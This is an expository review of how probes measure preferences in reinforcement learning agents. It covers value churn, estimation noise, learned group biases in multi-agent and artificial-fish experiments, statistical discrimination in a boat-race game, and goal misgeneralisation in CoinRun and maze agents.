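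Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, explain how an update in one state alters values in another. To a first approximation, training on action a in state s changes the value of action ā in state s̄ by

$$\Delta Q(\bar s, \bar a) \approx \alpha \; \nabla_\theta Q(\bar s, \bar a)^{\top} \nabla_\theta Q(s, a) \; \delta(s, a)$$

Here α is the learning rate, and δ is the amount by which the target exceeded the current estimate. The product of the two gradients measures how much the two values depend on the same network parameters, θ. In a table, every entry has its own parameter, so an update in one state doesn't change the values in other states.

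The formula is especially relevant to probes. An agent that keeps its values in a table would never change its initial values for a scene it did not encounter in training. A network's values for such a scene can rise, fall or change order, but only through updates made on other scenes.

Measuring action probabilities does not avoid the problem. Tang and Berseth found churn in PPO, and in TD3 and SAC, two actor-critic methods for continuous movements such as those of a simulated robot. PPO limits how much an update can change the policy in the states it is training on, but not in other states. They reduced churn and improved performance in most of their tests by adding a penalty for changing the network's outputs on a separate batch of experience.

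Churn matters less where one action is clearly better. Schaul and colleagues tried advantage learning, a method from Bellemare and colleagues that widens action gaps by lowering the values of the worse actions, and churn fell substantially. The wider gaps are not evidence of stronger preferences, since the method produces them by design. Schaul and colleagues also studied Catch, a toy game with a paddle and a falling ball that is small enough to calculate the true values. Well after the agent had learned to play perfectly, most changes in its preferred action occurred in states where the choice made no difference, and the preferred action seldom changed where a wrong move would miss the ball.

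### Errors in the estimates

If the estimates for left and right in the corridor had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, they would rank the two actions in the wrong order about 13 per cent of the time when the true gap was 0.162, and about 48 per cent of the time when it was 0.008. In practice, the two estimates come from the same network and probably share some errors, which cancel out when the experimenter subtracts one estimate from the other.

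Noise of this kind can change an agent's whole plan, even without a neural network. In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) trained agents to fly a spaceship to another planet and back. The agents stored their values in a table and had to minimise travel time while completing at least 88 per cent of trips. With a constant learning rate, 20 runs of 20,000 episodes each ended with four different plans: thirteen runs with one plan, four with another, two with a third that failed the 88 per cent requirement, and one with the best plan. The preferred plan also changed frequently within runs.

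When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, all 20 runs ended with the same plan. That plan was not the best one, so the agreement showed only that the noise had gone. The task is also unusually sensitive to noise, because a tiny error can move an action from just below the threshold to just above it. An ordinary agent with a single reward would probably be more stable.

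Q-learning also tends to overestimate action values, which is known as maximisation bias. Its target uses the highest estimated value in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high. In a standard example, the agent chooses between two actions. Going right ends the episode with a reward of zero. Going left leads to a state with many further actions, each with a random reward that averages −0.1. Going left is therefore a mistake, but with so many noisy estimates, at least one is usually above zero. Over 10,000 runs with ε at 0.1, Q-learning agents at first went left much more often than right. Even late in training, they went left more often than the 5 per cent that exploration alone would cause. Double Q-learning, which chooses the best action with one set of estimates and values it with another, almost eliminates the effect.

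The values in this example are poor estimates of the rewards, but they match the agent's behaviour. The agent went left because it overvalued left, and a copy frozen at that stage would show the same preference. The experimenter would miss this early behaviour only by freezing the agent later, when its estimates had improved.

Rarely visited scenes are a bigger problem, because the agent's behaviour there can be the opposite of what the action values suggest. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes PPO learning to navigate the Four Rooms gridworld. The critic overestimated the value of the bottom room and the cells along the left wall, which the agent seldom visited. The updated policy then avoided these areas, so the agent never gathered the experience needed to correct the estimates. This probably happened because ordinary outcomes fell short of the critic's inflated estimates,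 so PPO lowered the probability of the actions that produced those outcomes. An experimenter who reconstructed action values from this critic could find a preference for a room that the agent avoided.

Rarely chosen actions cause a milder version of the problem. With R2D2's ε of 0.01 and 18 possible actions, the agent explores any particular non-greedy action about once in 1,800 visits to a state. One of the compared values may therefore be based on much less experience than the other, although churn helps by occasionally changing which action is greedy.

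### When a probe describes training well

A probe is most likely to describe training correctly if the agent has converged, the action gap is large and the scene resembles ones the agent visited often. To establish convergence, an experimenter should check that the preference stays the same across several successive copies of the agent, since Pong shows that a steady score is not enough. Even then, the result covers only the last part of training. For instance, the agents of Köster and colleagues first learned a group bias and later unlearned it, so testing only the final copy would not have revealed the bias.

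The gap between the action values has to be large compared with how much it varies between copies of the agent. If the agent explores by softmax, the gap also has to be large compared with the temperature. For the test to resemble training, the agent should have encountered both options often in similar scenes and tried both actions, which only a training record can show.

### Setting saved copies beside the training record

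The same record would allow a direct test. The experimenter would save a copy of the agent (a checkpoint) at regular intervals and log every decision made in training, including the scene, the action values, the action taken and whether it was random. From the log, they would select the decisions where both options were available at similar distances. They would then use the action values measured in the probe at each checkpoint, and the exploration rule in force at the time, to predict how often the agent chose each option around that point in training.

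For example, if a checkpoint has a gap of 0.162 and the softmax temperature is 0.1, the agent should have gone left 83 per cent of the time. Over 400 independent decisions, the observed frequency should fall within about four percentage points of that in 19 cases out of 20. A frequency of 60 per cent would show that the probe had failed.

The log would also help to explain why a prediction failed. If the checkpoint's values predict the choices when computed for the actual training scenes but not for the probe scene, the probe's layout is probably the cause. If the checkpoint's values don't predict the choices even for the training scenes, but the values logged at each decision do, the agent's preferences must have changed between the decisions and the checkpoint.

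Agents like DQN already keep a partial record of their behaviour during training, because they learn from stored experience that includes the actions they took. In the DoubleDQN experiments of Schaul and colleagues, the store held the last million steps, or about 250,000 updates. An experimenter could run a checkpoint on the stored scenes and count how often its preferred action matches the one taken. Older entries would come from quite different versions of the network, so the experimenter would need to analyse them by age.

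It is hard to point to a study from 2025 or 2026 that compares measured preferences with the actions agents took during training, though one may well exist. Schaul and colleagues compared networks with each other, not with logged choices. Ding and colleagues came closer by recording the greedy policy at every episode. They note that the agent, which was also exploring, did not necessarily follow this policy, but the data they list do not include the actions it took.

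## Group preferences in agents that start with no experience

Köster and colleagues come closer to such a comparison than most, because they recorded both which partners their agents interacted with in training and which ones the agents chose in the probe. The probe offered frozen agents a choice between a red and a blue figure and measured how often they chose each.

The experiment addresses the old question in psychology of whether people innately favour their own group or learn to. People do so even when the groups are arbitrary, but every study participant has years of social experience, so the two explanations are hard to separate. A newly initialised neural network has no experience, so any bias it develops must come from its training.

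### How colour came to matter

Each run trained eight red agents and eight blue ones. Eight agents at a time moved around a two-dimensional world collecting red, green and blue resources, and could then fire a short-range beam at another agent to interact with it. The reward was proportional to the dot product of the two agents' inventories, which is large when both have collected a lot of the same thing. The product would be 12 if one agent held three green items and the other held four, and zero if one held only green items and the other only red ones. The agents' own colour did not affect the reward.

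In about half of an agent's episodes, all eight players had the same colour. The other half mixed the colours in a ratio that the researchers varied between runs, from 8:0 to 4:4. With the default ratio of 6:2, about 79 per cent of an agent's companions across training shared its colour. Even at 4:4, the figure was about 71 per cent, so every agent had more experience with its own group than with the other.

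In the probe, red and blue agents favoured the figure of their own colour. The bias was greatest in agents that had never met the other colour, and it shrank as the mixture became more even. It also shrank when the researchers gave the groups more similar colours, two shades of purple.

Köster and colleagues then changed the layout of the training environment. When a wall separated the groups, agents could see the other colour but not interact with it, and the bias was very strong. In another version, they divided the world into eight cells, seven of which had starting points for one red and one blue agent, so that an agent's only possible partner was usually of the other colour. The bias disappeared, except in runs where the two colours never met. To avoid a bias, agents had to earn rewards from interacting with the other group, not just see it.

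### A preference with no difference in reward behind it

Red and blue partners were equally rewarding, so accurate action values would show no gap between them. However, each group might have developed its own habit of collecting, say, green resources, which would have made partners from an agent's own group more rewarding. To rule this out, the researchers reran the experiment with only one colour of resource in each episode. They attribute the bias to familiarity, since agents had more opportunity to learn that approaching their own colour brings reward.

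The bias therefore results from incomplete learning. An experimenter who assumed the agents were acting optimally would wrongly conclude that they received more reward from their own colour.

An experimenter also could not infer the agents' training experience from their bias. The mixture of colours stayed the same throughout each run, while the bias appeared early and then slowly faded in all agents that had any contact with the other group. Köster and colleagues report that agents took longer to unlearn the bias than to acquire it, although they give no ratio. An early copy of an agent could therefore show a strong bias and a late copy almost none, even though both had the same mixture of companions.

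A choice between two colours may also reveal little about how an agent treats individuals. In a further experiment, each agent had one distinguishing pixel, and interacting with one particular member of each group froze both parties for longer than usual. Agents learned to avoid both of these bad partners when the delay was long and neither when it was short. At intermediate delays, they were better at avoiding the one in their own group. Across 13 runs, the size of this difference correlated with the strength of the group bias (r = 0.63, or 0.58 when the pixel was harder to see). Köster and colleagues suggest that agents who couldn't recognise the bad partner in the other group avoided the whole group instead. The probe for group bias used plain figures without the pixel, so it could not measure how an agent would treat a particular blue partner it had learned to recognise.

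### From the probe to the full game

Köster and colleagues used training records from five runs with the 6:2 mixture to compare how often agents interacted within and between colours with what random behaviour would produce. Agents interacted with others of their own colour more than expected. Even the two agents in the minority did so, although six of the seven other agents had the other colour.

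For the groups as a whole, the preference is therefore in the same direction in the probe and the training record. Köster and colleagues do not report whether the agents with the strongest bias in the probe also interacted most with their own colour in training, or whether the two measures rose and fell together.

A modest preference could lead an agent to choose its own colour almost every time in a small probe, but only slightly more often than the other colour in the full game. The agents had a discount factor of 0.99, so a greedy agent that valued an encounter with its own colour 10 per cent more than one with the other colour would choose the other colour only if it were at least ten steps closer. Such a large difference in distance is probably rare in a small probe. It would be more common in a larger world, so the agent would choose the other colour more often because it was nearer.

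Köster and colleagues also ran a test in the full game, with learning switched off and four agents of each colour. Some of the agents had trained only in evenly mixed groups, so they had not had more exposure to their own colour. When placed with agents trained at 6:2, they also interacted more with their own colour.

This could happen without any change in their preferences, because either party can start an interaction. Suppose each of the eight agents starts one interaction. If they all choose at random, each agent has 43 per cent of its interactions with its own colour, since three of its seven companions share it. Now suppose two red agents and two blue ones are biased, and are twice as likely to pick any given member of their own colour as any given member of the other. An unbiased agent's proportion then rises to about 48 per cent, purely because more of the agents that approach it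 share its colour. Someone who saw only the interactions might conclude that this agent was biased too.

### Artificial fish in two tests

McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023), in *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, measured the same preference in a controlled choice and in a free group. They modelled their experiment on a study of newly hatched zebrafish. Those fish came to prefer the pigment type they grew up with, regardless of their own pigment type.

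Each artificial fish was a PPO agent with a virtual body and a camera for eyes. Four orange fish trained together in one virtual cup and four blue fish in another, for a million steps. Their only reward was for curiosity. A network predicted how each action would change what the fish saw, and larger prediction errors earned larger rewards.

The researchers then froze each fish's weights and placed it in a tank with an orange shoal and a blue shoal. Both shoals made the same swimming movements but stayed in place. Over 1,000 trials per fish, they spent an average of 85.9 per cent of their time near the shoal of the familiar colour. Five fish spent more than 90 per cent of their time there and the other three between 55 and 63 per cent, so no individual fish was close to the average. (These individual figures allow an average of at most about 85 per cent, so at least one of the published numbers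 must be slightly off.) All eight had the same architecture and learning algorithm and differed only in their initial weights and experiences.

McGraw and colleagues used the free test to check that the choice test captured social grouping. They put all eight fish into one tank and measured the distances between them over another 1,000 trials. Every fish was closer on average to fish of its own colour than to the others, so the choice test had predicted the direction correctly for all eight.

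That is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the distance between two fish depends on how both of them move. If three orange fish follow a fourth that is indifferent to colour, all four will appear to prefer orange. This might be why the three fish with weak preferences in the choice test ended up with their own colour. The two colour groups in the free test may also have moved differently, because fish of the same colour had trained together, whereas the two shoals in the choice test behaved identically.

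McGraw and colleagues found large individual differences in both tests but did not report whether the same fish had the strongest preference in each. Their results therefore support using the choice test to predict which colour a fish will stay near, but not how strong that preference will be.

The fish also show how a frozen copy can differ from an agent that keeps learning. They were rewarded only for surprise, and according to McGraw and colleagues, they learned to approach their companions because these were the most unpredictable things in the cup. The tendency remained when learning stopped, and the probe found a preference for the familiar. The researchers believe that if learning had continued, the fish would have kept seeking out whatever was unpredictable and would probably not have developed a preference for their own group.

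### Choosing partners by colour in a boat race

In both of these experiments, colour carried no reward of its own. In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021) instead made colour a clue to how well a partner would perform. Statistical discrimination is economists' term for judging individuals by a visible trait that, in the judge's experience, tends to go with the quality that matters.

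In their game, six players cross a river in two-seat boats to reach apples on the other side. If both players in a boat paddle, it moves quickly. If one flails, the boat moves slowly whatever the partner does, and a partner that is paddling loses points. A good partner therefore paddles. Each player also wears a badge that identifies it throughout an episode, so an agent could in principle remember who had paddled in an earlier race.

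The learning agent trained with bots drawn from a community of 20. The bots were previously trained networks that no longer learned. Half of them were purple and half were teal, and half paddled while the other half flailed. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues created 11 versions of the community, which differed only in how closely colour was related to rowing style. In the most extreme versions, every bot of one colour paddled and every bot of the other flailed.

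They then froze the agent and tested it for 50 episodes among new bots whose colour was unrelated to their rowing. To measure whether the agent chose by colour or by conduct, they counted how often it shared a boat with each type of partner and calculated a discrimination index:

$$D = |P_{pc} - P_{tc}| + |P_{pd} - P_{td}| - |P_{pc} - P_{pd}| - |P_{tc} - P_{td}|$$

Here P is the number of shared boats, p and t stand for purple and teal, and c and d stand for cooperators (who paddle) and defectors (who flail). An agent that shared 25 boats with purple cooperators and 25 with purple defectors would have an index of 50, while one that shared 25 with purple cooperators and 25 with teal cooperators would have an index of −50. In practice the preferred type is not always available, so an agent that chooses partners only by colour typically scores between 28 and 48, and one that chooses at random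 scores between −10 and 10. But a score of zero does not prove that an agent ignores colour, because an agent that rowed only with purple cooperators would also score zero.

The researchers compared agents with and without a memory module, in episodes of two or eight races. These were the average scores.

| Memory | Races per episode | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
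| No | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| Yes | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Yes | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Agents with memory discriminated somewhat less by the last race, while agents without it discriminated more. Longer episodes reduced the scores by roughly 40 to 70 per cent. Even so, no type of agent reliably ignored colour, not even the most advanced, which had memory and eight races in which to use it.

The discrimination index also rose roughly in proportion to the correlation between colour and rowing in training. This surprised the researchers, because an agent that maximised its reward would fully exploit any detectable correlation. The proportional rise means that the measured preference contains information about the agent's training, unlike the preference for red or blue, which was not a reliable guide to it. This is probably because colour predicted reward in the boat race, so the agents had a reason to keep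 the preference. Further experience gradually removed the preference where colour predicted nothing.

In *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Comanescu and colleagues (2025) repeated the eight-race version with 600 test episodes per agent and again found that the bias carried over to the unbiased community. They think the preference reinforces itself because, once an agent has learned that purple partners are usually better, it rows mostly with them and has little experience that could correct the preference.

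They also trained agents that saw a crown on any player that had paddled for at least 75 per cent of its rowing in the latest race. The longer the crown stayed visible, the more the agents chose partners by conduct. When it stayed visible until the next choice of partner, conduct had on average come to outweigh colour by the last race. This held at every level of training bias except a perfect correlation between colour and conduct, where the crown added no information.

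But in the first race, before any crown had appeared, these agents discriminated about as much as the others. A probe that offers one choice between two strangers resembles that first race, so it would have measured about the same preference in agents that kept choosing by colour and in agents that soon stopped.

### What a motionless partner leaves out

The figures in Köster and colleagues' probe could not approach the agent or leave. In the training game, an agent that had just interacted froze for 16 frames and then disappeared for 50, and a third agent could reach a potential partner first. Whether a partner is likely to remain available affects action values as well as outcomes. Suppose again that an agent values an encounter with its own colour 10 per cent more. If partners of its own colour are still available when it arrives only 80 per cent of the time, and partners of the other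 colour always are, approaching its own colour is worth 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, against 1 for the other. The agent should then choose the other colour, even though it still prefers its own when both partners are available.

The boat race shows how much competition for partners can distort choice frequencies. On average, half of the potential partners were cooperators, but agents without crowns, or with crowns that vanished quickly, rowed with a cooperator less than half the time. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues consider it much more likely that the cooperators had already paired up with each other than that these agents preferred bad partners, though they acknowledge that their data can't distinguish the two explanations. If three of the five other players are cooperators, for example, an agent choosing at random has a 60 per cent chance of finding one. Once two of the cooperators have taken a boat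 together, its chance falls to 33 per cent.

The preference for colour rose with the training bias even though the test community was unbiased, so competition does not explain it. Agents also rowed with their previous partner about a third of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random choice among five players. The researchers think this probably reflects a shortage of partners rather than loyalty to individuals, because the game removes players who fail to finish a race. If three possible partners remained, random choice would give a third.

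These distortions are also the main reason to use a probe. Köster and colleagues designed theirs so that the behaviour of others would not confound the agent's choices, and the identical shoals of McGraw and colleagues served the same purpose. In a free group, colour is mixed up with how partners move, whom they approach and whether they are still available, whereas motionless figures differ only in colour. A similar probe could help show whether the agent in the boat race really preferred defectors. The agent would watch two players row and then choose between them when both were waiting. A probe without biased partners could also show whether the evenly trained agents of Köster and colleagues had acquired a bias of their own or were simply approached more often by their own colour, which the full game alone cannot show.

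## Maze agents choosing between unfamiliar objects

The tests for colour bias mostly offered agents the kinds of figure they had seen in training. An agent's behaviour is harder to predict when it meets new objects, or familiar objects in unfamiliar places, because its training rewards never covered those cases. Researchers first ran tests with unfamiliar objects and placements to study goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

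### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else is rewarded. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, handling the obstacles as competently as before.

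The share of levels in which an agent collects the coin is a poor measure of whether it is seeking the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. (They aimed to promote a remedy developed by their company, Aligned AI.) The agent got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time, but a crude policy that only moved right, with or without a jump, got it 55.50 per cent of the time, because the coin was often in the way. The researchers think the difference of 3.6 percentage points may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

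An agent can also miss the coin because it got lost, which isn't evidence about its goal. To separate the two kinds of failure, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is heading for some goal, not necessarily the right one, or it is following fixed reactions to whatever is in front of it. They tested the method on rule-generated paths in a 20-by-20 gridworld. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path was goal-directed when it led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when it wandered at random after the starting point had moved.

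A little variety in training can prevent the failure in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2 per cent of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. Maze agents required more variety. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept going to the corner after they moved the cheese. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location unless that region was quite large.

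Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a good training score does not rule the problem out. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce that agent. The researchers prove that an agent can learn the wrong goal under these conditions, not that it is likely to, which is consistent with a share of 2 per cent having worked in CoinRun.

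One proposed remedy is to have an adversary choose the training mazes, picking those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. In experiments, existing methods of this type resisted goal misgeneralisation better than ordinary training did, but not in every case. The remedy requires mazes where the two goals lead to different behaviour, and a reward that is correct in those mazes.

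### A value estimate that did not match the behaviour

Langosco and colleagues examined what the critic, the part of a PPO agent that estimates state values, had learned in CoinRun. They compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

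The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. Yet the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training, and fell once the agent had passed through. An experimenter who reconstructed action values from these estimates would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall or come back to it.

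So the critic and the policy had learned different substitutes for the coin. The difference did not show in training because the episode ended at the wall. This result is a reason not to treat a critic's estimates as an actor-critic agent's preferences outside its training environment. It does not apply directly to DQN, because a greedy DQN agent with the same inflated estimate for the wall would have stayed there.

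Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which accurate action values could mislead an experimenter. Agents collected keys to open chests and received a reward for each chest they opened. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and picking one up was valuable. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agents took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Measuring action values in the training maze would have correctly shown a high value for picking up a key, but not whether the agent would stop collecting keys once it had enough.

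### A yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line

Langosco and colleagues also trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 test episodes, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. By this measure, it preferred colour to shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original comparison favoured the gem. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of mazes, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20 per cent of the time. The agent might often have gone to the gem because the gem was the only object it could see.

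They therefore simplified the maze by fixing its size at five cells by five, removing dead ends so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other, and redrawing the objects in pure colours that stayed visible at low resolution. Training an agent took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train 100 agents for each condition, identical except for the random seed. They trained more than 1,000 agents and ran more than 10 million test episodes.

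The researchers tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded how often it reached one object before the other. An agent heading for a yellow line also stepped on an invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated a choice frequency of 80 per cent, not 100, as a full preference. They also recorded episode length. A trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one about 96, so a long average showed that an agent had lost its competence and that its choices were little evidence of a preference.

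Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original study, although several competent agents had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. When it was blue, some agents could no longer find their way reliably.

The proposed explanation depends on how the agents receive colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mix of red and green light with no blue. On a black background, the objects therefore appear in the two relevant channels as follows.

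| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel and earn the same reward. If it learns through the green channel, it can't see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem instead, apparently preferring colour to shape. Given a choice between the gem and a green line, the same agent can see both, and the line looks exactly as it did in training. It will probably choose the line, apparently showing the opposite preference. Which channel an agent comes to rely on seems to depend on its random seed.

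To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents against plain black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents divided about evenly, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, agents that favour the green line over the red one should also favour the yellow gem over the red line. They did, and the first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second, a correlation of about 0.75 between agents' choices in the two tests. The studies of artificial fish and of red and blue agents did not report such a comparison.

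The agents still varied a good deal. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, perhaps because it had learned about both colour and shape. Another experiment fits the explanation badly. The researchers trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where the line appears only in the red channel. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, because a yellow line looks just like a red one in that channel. About half pursued the gem instead, which the researchers could not explain. In other tests, these agents seemed to avoid blue and green lines, which they may have treated as walls, so the green in the yellow line might have deterred some of them.

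### Agents that differ only in their seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then looked for rarer differences. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three colour channels, and gave each agent 11 choices between pairs of objects. Only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement whenever both lines were a single pure colour, but was strongly drawn to purple lines.

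With 1,000 mazes per choice, sampling error is only about 1.6 percentage points, which is too small to produce a strong preference. Some oddities will still appear by chance among thousands of results, and the researchers dismissed one apparent contradiction, an agent that seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, as a statistical accident. If one agent in 512 has an unusual preference, an experimenter who trains 20 agents has about a 4 per cent chance of including one.

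Image classifiers vary in a similar way. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) found that networks trained to recognise photographs tended to group objects by shape rather than colour, much as people do. The strength of this tendency differed greatly between networks with different seeds and fluctuated during a single network's training. The networks classified images almost equally well, so, as in CoinRun, performance on the training task did not reveal the difference.

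### Two hundred and seventy-six choices

Langosco and colleagues tested their line-seeking agent on one unfamiliar choice, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested theirs on up to 14. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested each agent on 276 choices, enough to check whether its preferences form a consistent pattern and whether some of them predict the rest.

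Their agents also move through mazes on an eight-by-eight grid. Each cell is a wall with a probability of 0.2, and the programme discards any maze with an unreachable space. The agent and the goal start in random free cells. The agent receives an image of the whole maze, gains 1 point for reaching the goal, and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 200 steps. Every training episode uses a new maze, so an agent can't succeed by memorising routes or always heading for the same corner.

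The training goal is a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring in black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps with PPO. They then made copies of these agents and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a second goal, chosen from the eight that are red or black. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy one colour channel, so the results should mirror each other. Their main analysis of preferences used the resulting 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. For a later part of the study, they added 190 agents whose training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that brings no reward, for a total of 298.

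For the tests, the researchers added the colour green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, bringing the total to 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Every agent spent 100 episodes with each pair in random mazes, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

These probes therefore have no fixed layout. In any one maze, the agent may go to an object because it is closer, but over 100 mazes each object has the shorter route about equally often, so any remaining difference must come from the objects. However, the result is an average over layouts. If an agent picks a red cross over a blue ring in 75 per cent of episodes, it may have a moderate preference that it follows in every maze, or a strong one that it doesn't follow when the ring is much closer. Accidental contacts presumably also move the figures towards 50 per cent,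 as they did in the smaller mazes.

### One score for each object

To summarise an agent's choices, Brown and Young used the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. Each object gets a score, V, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

Two competitors with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 100 points gives the higher scorer a 64 per cent chance, and a lead of 400 gives it 91 per cent. The researchers treat "neither object" as a competitor with a score of zero. Suppose an agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 20 and neither in 20. In pairwise comparisons, A beats B by 3 to 1, A beats "neither" by 3 to 1, and B draws with "neither". Scores of 191 for A and zero for B fit all three results. If an object has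 a negative score, an agent given only that object would fail to reach it more often than not.

A set of scores can describe an agent's choices only if the odds of those choices are consistent. For example, if it picks A over B by 3 to 1 and B over C by 2 to 1, it has to pick A over C by 6 to 1. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents had only learned to reach a single goal and their choices between two unfamiliar objects had no effect on their reward.

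Brown and Young tested how consistent each agent's choices were by dividing its 276 pairs of objects into four groups and using scores calculated from three groups to predict the choices in the fourth. Averaged over all agents, including those trained with distractors, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs. The predicted frequencies were typically off by about nine percentage points.

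The researchers left out pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points, since the direction means little in a near-tie. Leaving them out raises the figure, but chance differences among the remaining pairs lower it. Over 100 episodes, an agent with no preference would show a difference of 10 points or more about 37 per cent of the time, and no method can predict the direction of a difference that is due to chance. Some of the 10 per cent of predictions that were wrong probably involved such differences.

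This is good evidence that preferences measured in one set of choices extend to others, within limits. The held-back pairs were not used to calculate the scores, but each object in them also appeared in many of the pairs that were. The mazes were new, but of the same kind as those in training. Brown and Young did not try the agents in a different task, such as a platform game or a maze with other agents in it. They also measured choice frequencies rather than action values, and name DQN and other methods with action values as an important next step. It is therefore still unknown whether a gap between action values in one maze would also predict these choices.

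### The lasting effect of earlier goals

Brown and Young also estimated how much an agent valued a single feature by averaging its scores for all of the 24 objects that had that feature. Shape generally mattered more than colour. This was clearest in agents trained on a cross, which also pursued crosses of other colours. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, mattered least. There were exceptions to the general pattern. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

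Agents trained in two stages kept much of their preference for features of the first goal, even when those features were absent from the second stage. One agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It learned to pursue crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had been rewarded for 3 million steps. The bias among red and blue agents faded in a setting where experience with the other colour contradicted it. In this case, the second-stage mazes contained no blue diamonds, so nothing contradicted the old preference.

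The result was different again when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, and valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. It could already reach the new goal by going to whatever was red, so it had little need to learn the shape. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned that a light signals food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

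The order in which an agent trained on two goals could therefore matter when the goals shared a feature. Two agents trained on the same goals for the same number of steps, but in a different order, can choose differently between a cross and a red object. A preference measured at the end reflects the whole training history, so an experimenter who knows only the last stage may misjudge where the preference came from.

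### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from a description of its training, without testing the agent. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network of 4.8 million parameters with a simulated learner that has ten adjustable numbers.

1. A list of ten features, four colours and six shapes, describes every object. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and a 0 for everything else.
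2. The learner's ten numbers, the latent variables w, all start at the same value. A fixed table, the saliency matrix S, converts them into a value for each feature, and an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.
3. The probability of choosing an object is proportional to the exponential of its value. Reaching neither object has a value of zero.
4. To simulate a stage of training, the method adjusts w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most improves the learner's chance of reaching the goal, with a bonus for keeping the choice uncertain. The size of the bonus is τ. Because of it, the goal's value settles at 1/τ and does not rise for ever.
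5. A second stage starts from the values of w that the first one left behind.
6. The researchers compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, adjust S, τ and the starting value to reduce the error, and repeat the simulation.

The last step fits 57 numbers, which all the agents share. The only part of the method specific to each agent is the list of goals and distractors that agent trained on.

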